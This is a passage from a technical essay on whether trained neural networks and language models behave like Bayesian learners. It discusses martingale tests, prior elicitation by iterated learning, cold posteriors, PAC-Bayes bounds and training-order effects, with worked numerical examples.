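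Linear regression shows what the two options mean for a transformer. Suppose each task is a list of weights $w$, drawn from a Gaussian, and the transformer has to predict $w \cdot x$ plus noise from examples in its input. Pretraining uses $M$ different tasks. A Bayesian whose prior covers only those $M$ tasks estimates the weights as an average of the known ones,

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},$$

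where $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A Bayesian whose prior is the full Gaussian uses ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and can estimate weights that never appeared in pretraining.

*TabMosaic* (2026) describes research that compares trained models with the exact Bayesian answer on artificial tasks, including work by Raventós and colleagues (2023). They report that models generalise past their pretraining prior once task diversity exceeds a threshold. To do this, a model has to depart from the Bayesian optimum for its own pretraining data. We could equally call it Bayesian with a wider prior than the data require.

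The result complicates the idea that pretraining data are the prior. As the number of tasks grows, the two predictors' answers on the training tasks become more similar, so the loss hardly distinguishes between them. The network's own inductive bias then determines which of the two priors it learns.

Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) predict which strategy a model uses from a trade-off between loss and complexity. We can write such a trade-off as a Bayesian choice between a memorising strategy, whose prior covers only the tasks in the data, and a generalising strategy, whose prior is the full distribution. If more complex strategies have a lower prior probability, the log odds are roughly

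$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorise})}{P(\text{generalise})} \approx N\,(L_G - L_M) - (K_M - K_G).$$

$N$ is the amount of training, $L_M$ and $L_G$ are the average losses of the two strategies, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are their complexities.

Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks than generalising, but it is more complex because the network has to store every task. Suppose storing a task takes 100 bits, and memorising 1,000 tasks saves 0.01 bits per prediction. Memorising then needs 100,000 bits of storage, which the savings offset after 10 million predictions. With 10,000 tasks, the storage rises to a million bits, and if the saving shrinks to 0.002 bits per prediction, offsetting it takes 500 million predictions, fifty times as many. These invented numbers illustrate how the trade-off can favour generalising when the pretraining tasks are diverse.

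Marty and colleagues used the same trade-off to predict when a network switches from colour to shape. It also fits Carroll and colleagues' observation that transformers can approach a general solution before a memorising one. To predict with it, we would need to know the full task distribution and have a short list of candidate strategies, and we have neither for language models.

### The martingale test

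Some consequences of Bayesian inference can be checked without knowing the prior. Take the two-coin learner after two heads, when it gives the next flip a 0.765 chance of heads. If that flip is heads, its prediction for the flip after that rises to 0.791. If it is tails, the prediction falls to 0.680. The average of these, weighted by the learner's own probabilities, is

$$0.765 \times 0.791 + 0.235 \times 0.680 = 0.765,$$

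which is the prediction it started with. A sequence of predictions whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. The property makes sense because a learner that expected to be more confident of heads after one more flip should already be more confident now.

Now suppose a language model also gives heads a probability of 0.765 after two heads, and 0.680 if tails follows, but 0.850 if heads follows. Its average next prediction, weighted by its own probabilities for heads and tails, is then 0.81. If the model generates its own flips and takes them as input, its predicted probability of heads will tend to rise, even though it has received no new information about the coin.

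Falck and colleagues tested language models for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), they found violations on several synthetic and toy tasks and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

The test can reject a Bayesian description but can't confirm one, since a model that always predicts 0.5 passes perfectly and learns nothing. A failure rules out only Bayesian descriptions that treat the flips as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Any model that predicts a sequence one token at a time defines a joint probability for the whole sequence, so its predictions for one fixed position, such as the tenth flip, automatically average out correctly. The test instead compares the prediction for the third flip with later predictions for the fourth, and these have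 to agree on average only under exchangeability. A Bayesian whose prior includes coins that wear down over time could therefore fail.

The violations count against the claim that language models do Bayesian inference for exchangeable data, which most accounts of in-context learning assume. A Bayesian description with a non-exchangeable prior over sequences is still possible, but such a prior would be much harder to write down and could easily be made to fit any behaviour.

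*From Drift to Coherence* describes a way to stabilise a language model's predictions so that they behave like a martingale. A result in Bayesian statistics shows that such predictions correspond to a posterior over some hidden quantity, even if nobody specified that quantity or a prior for it. Stabilising the predictions may make the model's uncertainty more useful, but the posterior describes the corrected model, not the original one.

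Similar checks exist for models that choose actions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that if a model picks actions by sampling from a posterior, shuffling the record of past actions and rewards can't change the choice probabilities. Two records with the same summary statistics must also give the same probabilities.

### Asking a model for its prior

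If a language model does behave like a Bayesian learner, we might be able to get its prior out by prompting. Simply asking for it is unreliable, since what a model writes about its assumptions may not match how it uses evidence. Iterated learning avoids this by using only the model's inferences. For the two coins it would work as follows:

1. Pick either coin and flip it.
2. Show the result to the model and ask which coin produced it.
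3. Flip the coin that the model names, and show it the new result in a fresh prompt.
4. Repeat many times and record how often the model names each coin.

The idea comes from models of how a language changes as each generation learns it from the last. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes the underlying theory. In a chain of Bayesian learners, where each learns from data the previous one produced, the influence of the first dataset fades and the prior alone determines the final distribution. If one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior, then that hypothesis and the data it generates are a draw from their joint distribution. When the next learner samples a hypothesis from the posterior given that data, the result is another draw from the prior. Each round therefore leaves the prior unchanged, and the chain approaches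 it from any starting point.

Researchers have tried this with language models, but the theory requires the model to sample its answers from the posterior. A model that always gives the most probable answer can produce something very different. With one flip per round, the two-coin chain ends at these frequencies:

| Prior probability of the heads-heavy coin | Frequency if the model samples | Frequency if it gives the most probable answer |
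|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

With a prior of 0.7, the most probable answer is whichever coin the flip favors, so each coin is the answer half the time. With a prior of 0.9, one flip is never enough to change the answer. After pretraining, developers also train language models to give answers that people like, which could push the models away from sampling.

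The model must also use the same likelihood as the experimenter. If it treats a report of a flip as possibly mistaken, the chain will generally settle somewhere other than the model's prior. Almost any fixed way of answering makes the chain settle somewhere, so a stable result doesn't show that the model has a prior. If researchers use the method to ask when some future event will happen, it is safest to read the chain as a description of how the model tends to answer that question in that wording, not as evidence about when the event will happen.

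Researchers could make such results more convincing by running two chains, one that shows the model one flip per round and one that shows it ten. Under the theory, both chains should reach the same final distribution. If they settle at different frequencies, no single prior with the assumed likelihood explains the model's answers. If they agree, researchers can then test whether the elicited prior predicts the model's answers to datasets that neither chain produced.

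## Changing the weight given to the data

Bayes' rule raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power one, but researchers who build Bayesian neural networks often choose another power because their networks then predict better. If the data came from the assumed prior and likelihood, and the calculation were exact, no other power could do better on average. An improvement therefore means that something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the calculation, and anyone who wants to write down a network's prior needs to know which.

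### Tempering and cooling

Researchers write the power as $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. Likelihood tempering applies it to the likelihood alone, and a cold posterior applies it to the prior as well:

$$P_{\text{tempered}}(\theta \mid S) \propto P(\theta)\,P(S \mid \theta)^{1/T}, \qquad P_{\text{cold}}(\theta \mid S) \propto \big[P(\theta)\,P(S \mid \theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1/2$, tempering counts every training example twice, and cooling also counts the prior twice. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10 against a hypothesis and the data favour it by 2 nats of log-likelihood, a factor of 7.39.

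| Rule | Calculation | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 0.1 × 7.39 | 0.74 |
| Tempered, $T = 1/2$ | 0.1 × 7.39² | 5.46 |
| Cold, $T = 1/2$ | (0.1 × 7.39)² | 0.55 |

Cooling a posterior makes its most probable hypothesis even more probable, whereas tempering can make a different hypothesis the most probable. As the temperature falls towards zero, a cold posterior puts all its probability on the weights that were most probable before cooling, while a tempered posterior puts it on the weights that fit the data best, even if the prior made them very improbable.

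Tempering has no effect on a 0-1 likelihood, because zero and one stay the same under any positive power. Cooling can still matter, depending on whether we cool functions or weights. For the two-input unit from the first section, with weights spread evenly over a square, three functions remain once we know that (1,1) gives 1. They have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and squaring and renormalising these gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Doing the same to the density over weights changes nothing, because it is flat over all the weights that fit. Mingard's adjustment, which raised $P_B$ to a power slightly above one, cools functions, while the experiments below cool weights.

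With a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is the same as a tempered posterior with a narrower prior, because raising a Gaussian to the power $1/T$ multiplies its variance by $T$. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci et al., 2021) concludes that the difference between the two hardly matters in practice if researchers try enough prior variances. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) points out that, for regression with Gaussian noise, tempering multiplies the assumed noise variance by $T$. Cooling then multiplies both the noise variance and the prior variance by $T$, which, as in the first section, leaves the most probable weights unchanged and shrinks only the spread around them.

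### How much cooling helps

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested two networks. ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and a network combining convolutions with an LSTM classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Every weight had a standard normal prior. The researchers sampled weights with Langevin dynamics, in which the strength of the added noise sets the temperature, and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks for the photographs and 7 for the reviews.

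At $T = 1$ the averaged ResNets classified 88.2% of the test images correctly. A single ResNet trained with SGD reached 92.22%, so the Bayesian average made about one and a half times as many errors. Its accuracy rose much higher below $T = 1/10$, and it still beat the SGD network at $T = 1/10{,}000$. On the film reviews, accuracy was 81.95% at $T = 1$, and temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2 worked best.

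An inaccurate sampler is the most obvious explanation for the poor results at $T = 1$, since nobody can calculate these posteriors exactly. Wenzel and colleagues monitored statistics whose correct distribution they knew, and 98.9% of those for the ResNet fell inside their 99% intervals. They also ran the sampler on tiny networks with artificial data generated from the prior. On these networks, $T = 1$ was best, as theory requires, and the results agreed with those of a slower, more exact sampler. On the real tasks, $T = 1$ still performed poorly with larger batches and when the results were extrapolated to infinitely many sampled networks. These checks make a seriously inaccurate sampler unlikely, although agreement on networks with ten units per layer is weak evidence that the sampler is accurate for a ResNet.

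The prior looked much worse, because when the researchers drew random ResNets from it, a typical one assigned nearly all the training photographs to the same few classes. The standard normal prior thus puts most of its probability on networks in which the contents of a photograph barely affect its label. Changing the prior's variance didn't remove the cold posterior effect, and in fully connected networks the effect grew with depth and width.

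To test the optimiser's bias, they trained a ResNet with SGD, switched to posterior sampling for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back. SGD recovered its usual accuracy, so sampling had not lost a favourable starting position that SGD depends on. However, this doesn't rule out a bias in SGD's own steps. Peleg and Hein saw SGD improve random networks that already fitted the data, and the same could be happening here.

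### A bad prior over weights

Fortuin explains that researchers had often considered Gaussian weight priors sufficient because they thought the architecture should carry the modeller's assumptions. To look for better priors, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, trained ordinary networks with SGD, without any penalty on the weights, and examined the final weights. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavy tails, meaning many values were near zero and a few were very large. In convolutional networks, weights for neighbouring pixels were strongly correlated.

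They then built these patterns into priors and sampled the posteriors. For fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, heavy-tailed priors lowered the test error at $T = 1$ and removed or even reversed the cold posterior effect. This is good evidence that a bad prior can cause the effect. The heavy-tailed priors improved calibration on Fashion-MNIST but worsened it on rotated MNIST digits.

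Convolutional networks gave a different result. Heavy-tailed priors reduced the cold posterior effect, but they mostly made predictions worse at low temperatures. Correlated Gaussian priors improved a ResNet's predictions on CIFAR-10, but they helped most at low temperatures and so made the effect larger. The size of the effect is therefore a poor measure of a prior's quality, since a prior can shrink it by worsening predictions at low temperatures.

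### Curated labels

Perhaps the likelihood understates what the labels tell us. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, observes that the makers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet left out ambiguous images. He models this with $S$ people who label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If each person chooses label $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, the probability that all of them choose it is

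$$p(y \mid x, \theta)^S,$$

which is the ordinary likelihood tempered at $T = 1/S$.

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. Three labellers all choose "cat" with probability 0.729 and all choose "dog" with probability 0.001. The remaining 0.27 is the probability that they disagree. Wenzel and colleagues had shown that a tempered classifier becomes a proper Bayesian model if the leftover probability goes to an additional outcome, but they rejected this because they considered it un-Bayesian to invent an outcome that can't occur. In Aitchison's model, the additional outcome is disagreement among the labellers, which does occur and leads the dataset's makers to throw the image away.

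Rescaling the tempered probabilities to add up to one changes their effect. If a second network gives "cat" only 0.5, a picture of a cat favours the first network by 1.8 to 1. Squaring both likelihoods raises this to 3.24 to 1. If we then rescale the squared class probabilities, the two networks give "cat" 0.988 and 0.5, and the ratio is only 1.98 to 1. This happens because rescaling redistributes the leftover probability among the classes, and uncertain networks have more of it. A full Bayesian treatment would also have to include the discarded images, which nobody has, so Aitchison expects the best temperature to be only roughly $1/S$. His experiments on artificial data are consistent with this.

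His most direct test used Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. He compared a random set of 12,500 galaxies with a curated set of the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, training on 2,500 from each. As the temperature fell, test error changed by a factor of about three on the curated set and by about 20% on the random set. This supports his theory, but the curated galaxies are also easier to classify, so curation is not the only difference between the two sets.

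Aitchison also trained on CIFAR-10H, which provides about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 images, and the benefit of tempering nearly vanished. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the labels agree for almost half of the images, and multiplying 50 identical likelihoods is the same as tempering one of them at $T = 1/50$. Training on all the labels at $T = 1$ would therefore largely reproduce the benefit of tempering, whatever its cause. He acknowledges the similarity and replies that a Bayesian has to condition on all the labels anyway.

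### Augmented images and label noise

Data augmentation trains a network on randomly altered copies of each image, such as mirror images and shifted crops. The usual procedure averages the log-likelihood over the copies. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.4 for its mirror image, and "dog" is the only other class. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$ for "cat" and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.24$ for "dog". These don't add up to one, so the result isn't a valid likelihood.

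Izmailov and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), conclude that the cold posterior effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation". The effect disappeared when they used a very accurate sampler and no augmentation. Noci and colleagues found that turning off augmentation was enough to remove the effect from image models like those of Wenzel and colleagues. Wenzel and colleagues had already trained a ResNet without augmentation or batch normalisation (a technique that rescales each unit's outputs using the other examples in the batch). It scored 87.1% at $T = 1$ and 87.8% at its best temperature, a gain of 0.7 percentage points, compared with more than four for the original network.

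Augmentation probably accounts for most of the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10, but it can't be the only cause, because the network for film reviews showed the effect without it. The invalid likelihood doesn't fully explain augmentation's role either. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built networks with valid likelihoods for augmented data, and the effect persisted. In *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Bachmann and colleagues argue that tempering the likelihood alone is enough to correct the misspecification that augmentation introduces.

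Another possibility is that the likelihood assumes noisier labels than the dataset contains. In regression, modellers can lower the noise variance, but the standard likelihood for classification has no such setting. Tempering would help by acting like a lower assumed error rate. If a model assumes that each label is wrong with probability 10%, every training error divides a function's likelihood by nine relative to a correct prediction. Doubling the exponent on the likelihood changes the nine to 81, which is equivalent to assuming an error rate of about 1.2%. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Kapoor and colleagues (2022) found that modelling label noise correctly reduces the cold posterior effect but doesn't remove it.

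When Aitchison added random errors to CIFAR-10 labels, the cold posterior effect weakened and eventually reversed. He takes this as evidence that data curation, rather than a bad weight prior, causes the effect. But the result fits equally well with a likelihood that assumes more label noise than the original data contain, because adding errors makes that assumption more accurate.

### Where the question stands

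By 2026 researchers had found several conditions that produce the effect, but no single cause behind all of them. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), the effect implies underfitting as well as misspecification, so the ordinary posterior fits even the training data too loosely. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures were associated with better performance in networks that learned to play miniature Atari games by trial and error. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the effect as a reason to question both priors and methods of inference.

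The clearest recent result shows that cooling can help even when the prior and likelihood are both correct. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, study a popular approximation that treats the weights as independent under the posterior. Take linear regression with two weights, each with prior variance 1, and inputs that always have $x_1 = x_2$. The data then determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. Suppose there are enough data to make the exact posterior's inverse covariance

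$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 51 & 50 \\ 50 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The approximation ignores the off-diagonal entries and gives each weight a variance of 1/51. At the input (1,1), which resembles the training data, the exact variance of the prediction is 2/101 and the approximate variance is 2/51, almost twice as large. At (1,−1), the exact variance is 2, and the approximate variance is 51 times too small. Cooling multiplies the approximate variance by $T$, so a temperature of about 0.5 corrects the variance at (1,1) but makes the prediction at (1,−1) even more overconfident.

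This can't explain the original results of Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled the posterior without assuming independence, but it applies to many Bayesian networks that people use. Zhang and Randrianarisoa analyse the same approximation in networks with one wide hidden layer and no non-linearity, where its predictions revert to the prior as the number of hidden units $M$ grows. A temperature proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$ can recover the exact posterior's mean prediction, and one proportional to $1/M$ can recover its variance, but none of the schedules they study recovers both.

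### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Once the exponent can vary, we might ask whether the likelihood has to be a probability at all. Zhang and Randrianarisoa describe tempering as a form of generalised Bayesian updating, a framework due to Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016). It uses the rule

$$P_w(\theta \mid S) \propto P(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-w\sum_i \ell(\theta, z_i)\Big),$$

where $\ell(\theta, z_i)$ is any loss on example $z_i$ and $w$ sets how much the data count. Log loss with $w = 1$ gives ordinary Bayes, and log loss with $w = 1/T$ gives tempering. The loss could also be squared error or a count of mistakes, so the user doesn't need a full model of how the data arise.

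Weighting the loss preserves some properties of Bayes' rule. Losses add up, so updating on two batches in turn gives the same answer as updating on both at once, provided $w$ stays fixed. This isn't true of repeated cooling. If the 2 nats in the worked case arrive in two equal batches and we cool after each one, the posterior odds are 0.04 instead of 0.55, because the contributions of the prior and the first batch are squared twice. The odds between two functions with equal losses also stay at their prior value, so the test for a fixed prior described earlier still works for any loss that is the same for all perfectly fitting functions.

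The generalised posterior is also the distribution $q$ that minimises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\Big[\sum_i \ell(\theta, z_i)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P),$$

a compromise between low loss and staying close to the prior. Under standard conditions it concentrates on the weights with the lowest expected loss as data accumulate. Those are the best available weights by that measure, even if no weights describe the data correctly. Guarantees about test error can survive too. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* notes that some of the tightest PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the test error of predictors drawn from a posterior, contain a temperature that balances the prior against the data.

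Changing the weight means that the posterior can no longer, in general, be interpreted as a probability of being right. Take the two coins from the previous section, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time and are equally likely at first. After one head, the correct probability for the heads-heavy coin is 80%, but with $w = 2$ the posterior is 94%. The learner's own predictions imply that this posterior will fall to 88% on average after one more flip, which violates the martingale property. The evidence is also no longer the probability of the data, so MacKay's method of comparing models loses its original justification.

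The rule also doesn't determine $w$. In ordinary Bayes the likelihood has a natural scale, but how much a loss counts depends on the units it is measured in. Wenzel and colleagues mention statisticians who protect against misspecified models with temperatures above one, which give the data less weight, but the neural network experiments favour temperatures far below one. With enough data the choice may matter little for prediction, since *Priors Matter* cites a proof that tempering doesn't affect predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample.

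### Telling a wrong prior from a wrong likelihood

In the worked case, prior odds of 0.1 and a likelihood with a doubled exponent gave tempered odds of 5.46. Prior odds of 0.74 and an ordinary likelihood would give the same result, so nobody could tell from the posterior alone which learner produced it.

The repairs are ambiguous in the same way. Fortuin and colleagues explain that one can add augmented images to the likelihood as extra terms, or use a prior that favours functions that give an image and its mirror image the same label. Wenzel and colleagues prove that the posterior from an augmented likelihood is also an ordinary posterior under some other prior. They admit that this is almost vacuous, because a prior fitted to one dataset, like the effective prior discussed earlier, can reproduce any posterior.

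Changing the amount of data can separate the two faults, because the prior counts only once while each example adds another likelihood term. If twice as much data gives an advantage of 4 nats, the learner with the doubled exponent reaches odds of 298 and the other reaches 40. An error in the prior should therefore do most harm when data are scarce. Wenzel and colleagues compared the posterior at $T = 1$ with SGD under the same prior on smaller training sets. On film reviews the posterior deteriorated faster than SGD, as expected if the prior was bad, but on photographs it deteriorated more slowly.

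## Priors that depend on data, order or computation

Tempering changes how much the data count but keeps the other requirements of the classical definition of a prior. The learner must have a single prior before seeing the data, and the order of the data must not matter. The probabilities must add up to one and respect every logical consequence of what the learner knows. Trained networks fit poorly with most of these requirements, and priors over programs fit poorly with the rule that probabilities add up to one. Statisticians and logicians have developed a weaker version of each requirement.

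A weaker definition of a prior describes more learners, but one that described every possible learner would be useless. An ordinary prior over functions is easy to refute in principle, because no such prior is right if the odds between two functions differ across training sets that both functions fit. For each weaker definition, we should therefore ask which observations could still refute it.

### Priors learned from part of the data

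Training changes a network's features to suit the data, which is why the untrained prior failed on CIFAR-10. Quintin's roundup of papers on SGD's inductive biases describes two that tracked the tangent kernel during training and found that it gradually aligned with the training labels. What a network learns easily later therefore depends partly on the data it has already trained on. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* similarly notes that the weights are far from any uninformed prior after a few passes through the data.

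One response is to choose the prior after looking at some of the data. PAC-Bayes theory shows when this is legitimate. It limits the test error of a randomised classifier, which draws its weights from a distribution $Q$ for each prediction. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, use the following version. Choose a prior $P$ and two numbers $\beta$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ examples $S$,

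$$L(Q) \leq \frac{1}{\beta}L_S(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(1/\delta)}{2\beta(1-\beta)\,n}.$$

$L(Q)$ is the expected error on new data and $L_S(Q)$ is the error on $S$. In this theory, $Q$ is called the posterior, but it doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule.

Suppose a classifier has an error of 2% on 60,000 training examples, and let $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If the KL divergence between $Q$ and $P$ is 3,000 nats, the bound is 14%. If it is 30,000 nats, the bound is 104%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

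If we could choose $P$ after seeing all the examples, we would set it equal to $Q$. The divergence would then be zero, and the bound would wrongly imply a low test error even for a network that had memorised random labels. The prior therefore has to be independent of the examples in $L_S$, but it can depend on other data, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains. We can train a network on one part of the data, centre $P$ on its weights, and calculate the bound on the rest, while still using all the data to train $Q$. Suppose we use half of the 60,000 examples for the prior, and this reduces the divergence from 30,000 nats to 1,000. The bound drops from 104% to 11%, even though we calculate it on only 30,000 examples.

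Dziugaite and colleagues show that a prior that depends on the data can be essential. In their toy problem, a linear classifier learns from 100 noisy examples in one pass, taking smaller steps as it goes, so the earliest examples leave the most noise in its weights. Even the best prior chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution gives an error bound above 100%, but letting the prior also depend on the first 24 examples lowers the bound to about 15%. For networks trained on MNIST with SGD, they obtained a bound of 11%, compared with a previous best published figure of 46%.

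However, a bound of this kind covers only the step from $P$ to $Q$. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compared priors trained on part of the data with a prior fixed in advance, which gives a network higher probability the further it can be compressed. They trained networks in a random low-dimensional slice of weight space and rounded the weights coarsely, which reduced one MNIST network to 0.38 kilobytes. Their bounds on test error were:

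| Dataset | Prior fixed in advance | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The trained priors look far better, but in these experiments almost all the learning took place while the prior was being trained. The divergence was close to zero, so the bound amounted to testing a finished network on held-out images. Lotfi and colleagues found that this simple test gave bounds at least as good as earlier, more elaborate ones with trained priors. They conclude that only the fixed prior helps to explain generalisation, which seems right when almost all the learning goes into the trained prior. Dziugaite and colleagues also say that a held-out test certifies a classifier without explaining it. Their toy problem is a better case for trained priors, because the prior there uses a quarter of the data and the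 analysis shows why those examples matter.

A prior can depend on all the training examples if the algorithm that chooses it is differentially private, meaning that changing one example barely changes the distribution of the algorithm's output. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) proves that a looser version of the PAC-Bayes bound still holds for such priors, and *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) gets tight bounds with priors trained by a private version of SGD.

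In all these cases a test error above the bound would count against the assumptions, because if they hold, this should happen at most 5% of the time when $\delta = 0.05$. But the bound limits only the number of errors, so two networks with the same bound can make completely different mistakes.

### When the order of training matters

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result, but it can affect the result of gradient descent. For example, a learner might have one adjustable number $p$, its predicted probability of heads, which starts at 0.5. After each coin flip, it moves $p$ a fifth of the way towards 1 for heads or 0 for tails, which is a step of gradient descent on squared error. Heads then tails takes $p$ to 0.6 and then 0.48, while tails then heads takes it to 0.4 and then 0.52. A prior over coins would give the same prediction in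 both cases, so no such prior describes this learner.

The learning rate determines how much the order matters. If the learner instead moves $p$ halfway toward the first flip, a third of the way toward the second and a quarter of the way toward the third, $p$ is the average of the flips and the starting value, so both sequences end at 0.5.

Path dependence is how much a trained model's behaviour depends on such details of training. When it is strong, we can't tell which of two solutions training will find just by comparing how simple they are. We also have to know what the network learns first, and whether that makes other things easier or harder to learn.

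The best-known evidence comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs similar to those in training. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

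According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the models fall into two basins of the loss. Models in one basin use syntax, while those in the other mostly check whether the two sentences share words.

This result doesn't rule out a fixed prior, because a posterior over functions also predicts that repeated draws will differ when the data leave a question open. A fixed prior fails only if the order of the training examples changes how often each outcome occurs. We could test this by training networks from many random starts under each of two orders. If 30% of the networks learned syntax under one order and 70% under the other, no prior over functions could account for both. McCoy and colleagues changed the order and the starting weights together, so we can't tell from their runs whether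 order has this effect.

Some differences between runs are also noise from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, compared with an estimated 0.21 for an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The choice of test examples therefore accounts for over 90% of the variance in the smaller model and about 14% in the larger one.

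More recent studies vary the order by itself. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the order and the starting weights had similar effects on accuracy outside the training distribution, and that neither affected accuracy within it. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator repeatedly and scored how closely its images resembled real ones. Varying only the order produced 51% of the usual standard deviation in scores, while varying only the starting weights produced 67%. Most of the spread from the order came from a few bad runs.

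These studies show that a different shuffle can change an individual result. They don't show that the difference would remain after averaging over many random starts, and it is this remaining difference that a prior over functions rules out. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) comes closer, because it compares strategies for ordering the data. With one fixed random order, networks trained from all six seeds generalised within 700 passes. Another random strategy led to memorisation and a third strategy to no learning, but each of these two was run with only one seed, and all the experiments used a single task.

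Language model pretraining looks more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten runs at each of five model sizes and concludes that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses some of the same runs to track which kinds of text contribute most and least to learning. It found the same broad pattern across seeds, except in one run where learning failed. These measurements are fairly coarse, though, and the BERT models also looked alike until researchers tested them on unusual sentence pairs.

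### When training forgets where it started

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied another detail of training, the overall scale of the starting weights. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from scales between 0.1 and 2.5. With a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, SGD always fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes left the gap almost unchanged.

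An untrained prior probably can't explain this gap. The networks use batch normalisation, which should cancel the scale of the weights before it affects the labels. If so, the prior over labellings is nearly the same at every scale, and the gap must arise during training. One plausible reason is that a step of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less than a small one.

The gap depended strongly on the training recipe. With Adam it was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned version of SGD, with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and augmented images, removed it and reached 94.2% accuracy. Das and colleagues argue that noise from small batches, explicit penalties on the weights and adaptive step sizes all erase the effect of the starting point, at different speeds. The recipes that people use in practice may therefore be less path dependent than slow, plain SGD, which would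 make the resulting networks easier to describe with a prior. However, the experiments test only the scale of the starting weights. A recipe that removes the effect of scale could still be sensitive to the direction of the weights or to the order of the data.

### A distribution over training runs

If a prior over functions can't represent the effect of order, we can put probabilities on whole training runs instead. Let $\pi$ be the order of the examples and $T(\theta, S, \pi)$ the function that training finds from starting weights $\theta$. Then

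$$P(f \mid S, \pi) = \int \mathbb{1}[T(\theta, S, \pi) = f]\,P_{par}(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This is the earlier definition of an untrained network's prior, except that we train each network before checking which function it computes. We can add batch noise and other random choices in the same way.

The new definition covers every order effect, but it doesn't connect the probabilities for one order or dataset to those for another, and even ten examples have 3,628,800 orders. The odds between two functions can change freely, so the test of constant odds no longer applies. We have to run the training to find out what the distribution predicts. No set of results could refute the definition unless we add assumptions about how $T$ behaves.

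The order of the data may matter mainly near the beginning of training. Dziugaite and colleagues compared networks trained on all the data with networks trained only on an initial portion, starting both in the same way. Sharing even part of the first pass made the final weights much more alike, which suggests that most of the variability in SGD arises early. If so, we could treat the network after this early stage as a prior that depends on the first examples, and describe the rest of training as an ordinary Bayesian update. The constant-odds test would then apply to that later training.

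### Probabilities that don't add up to one

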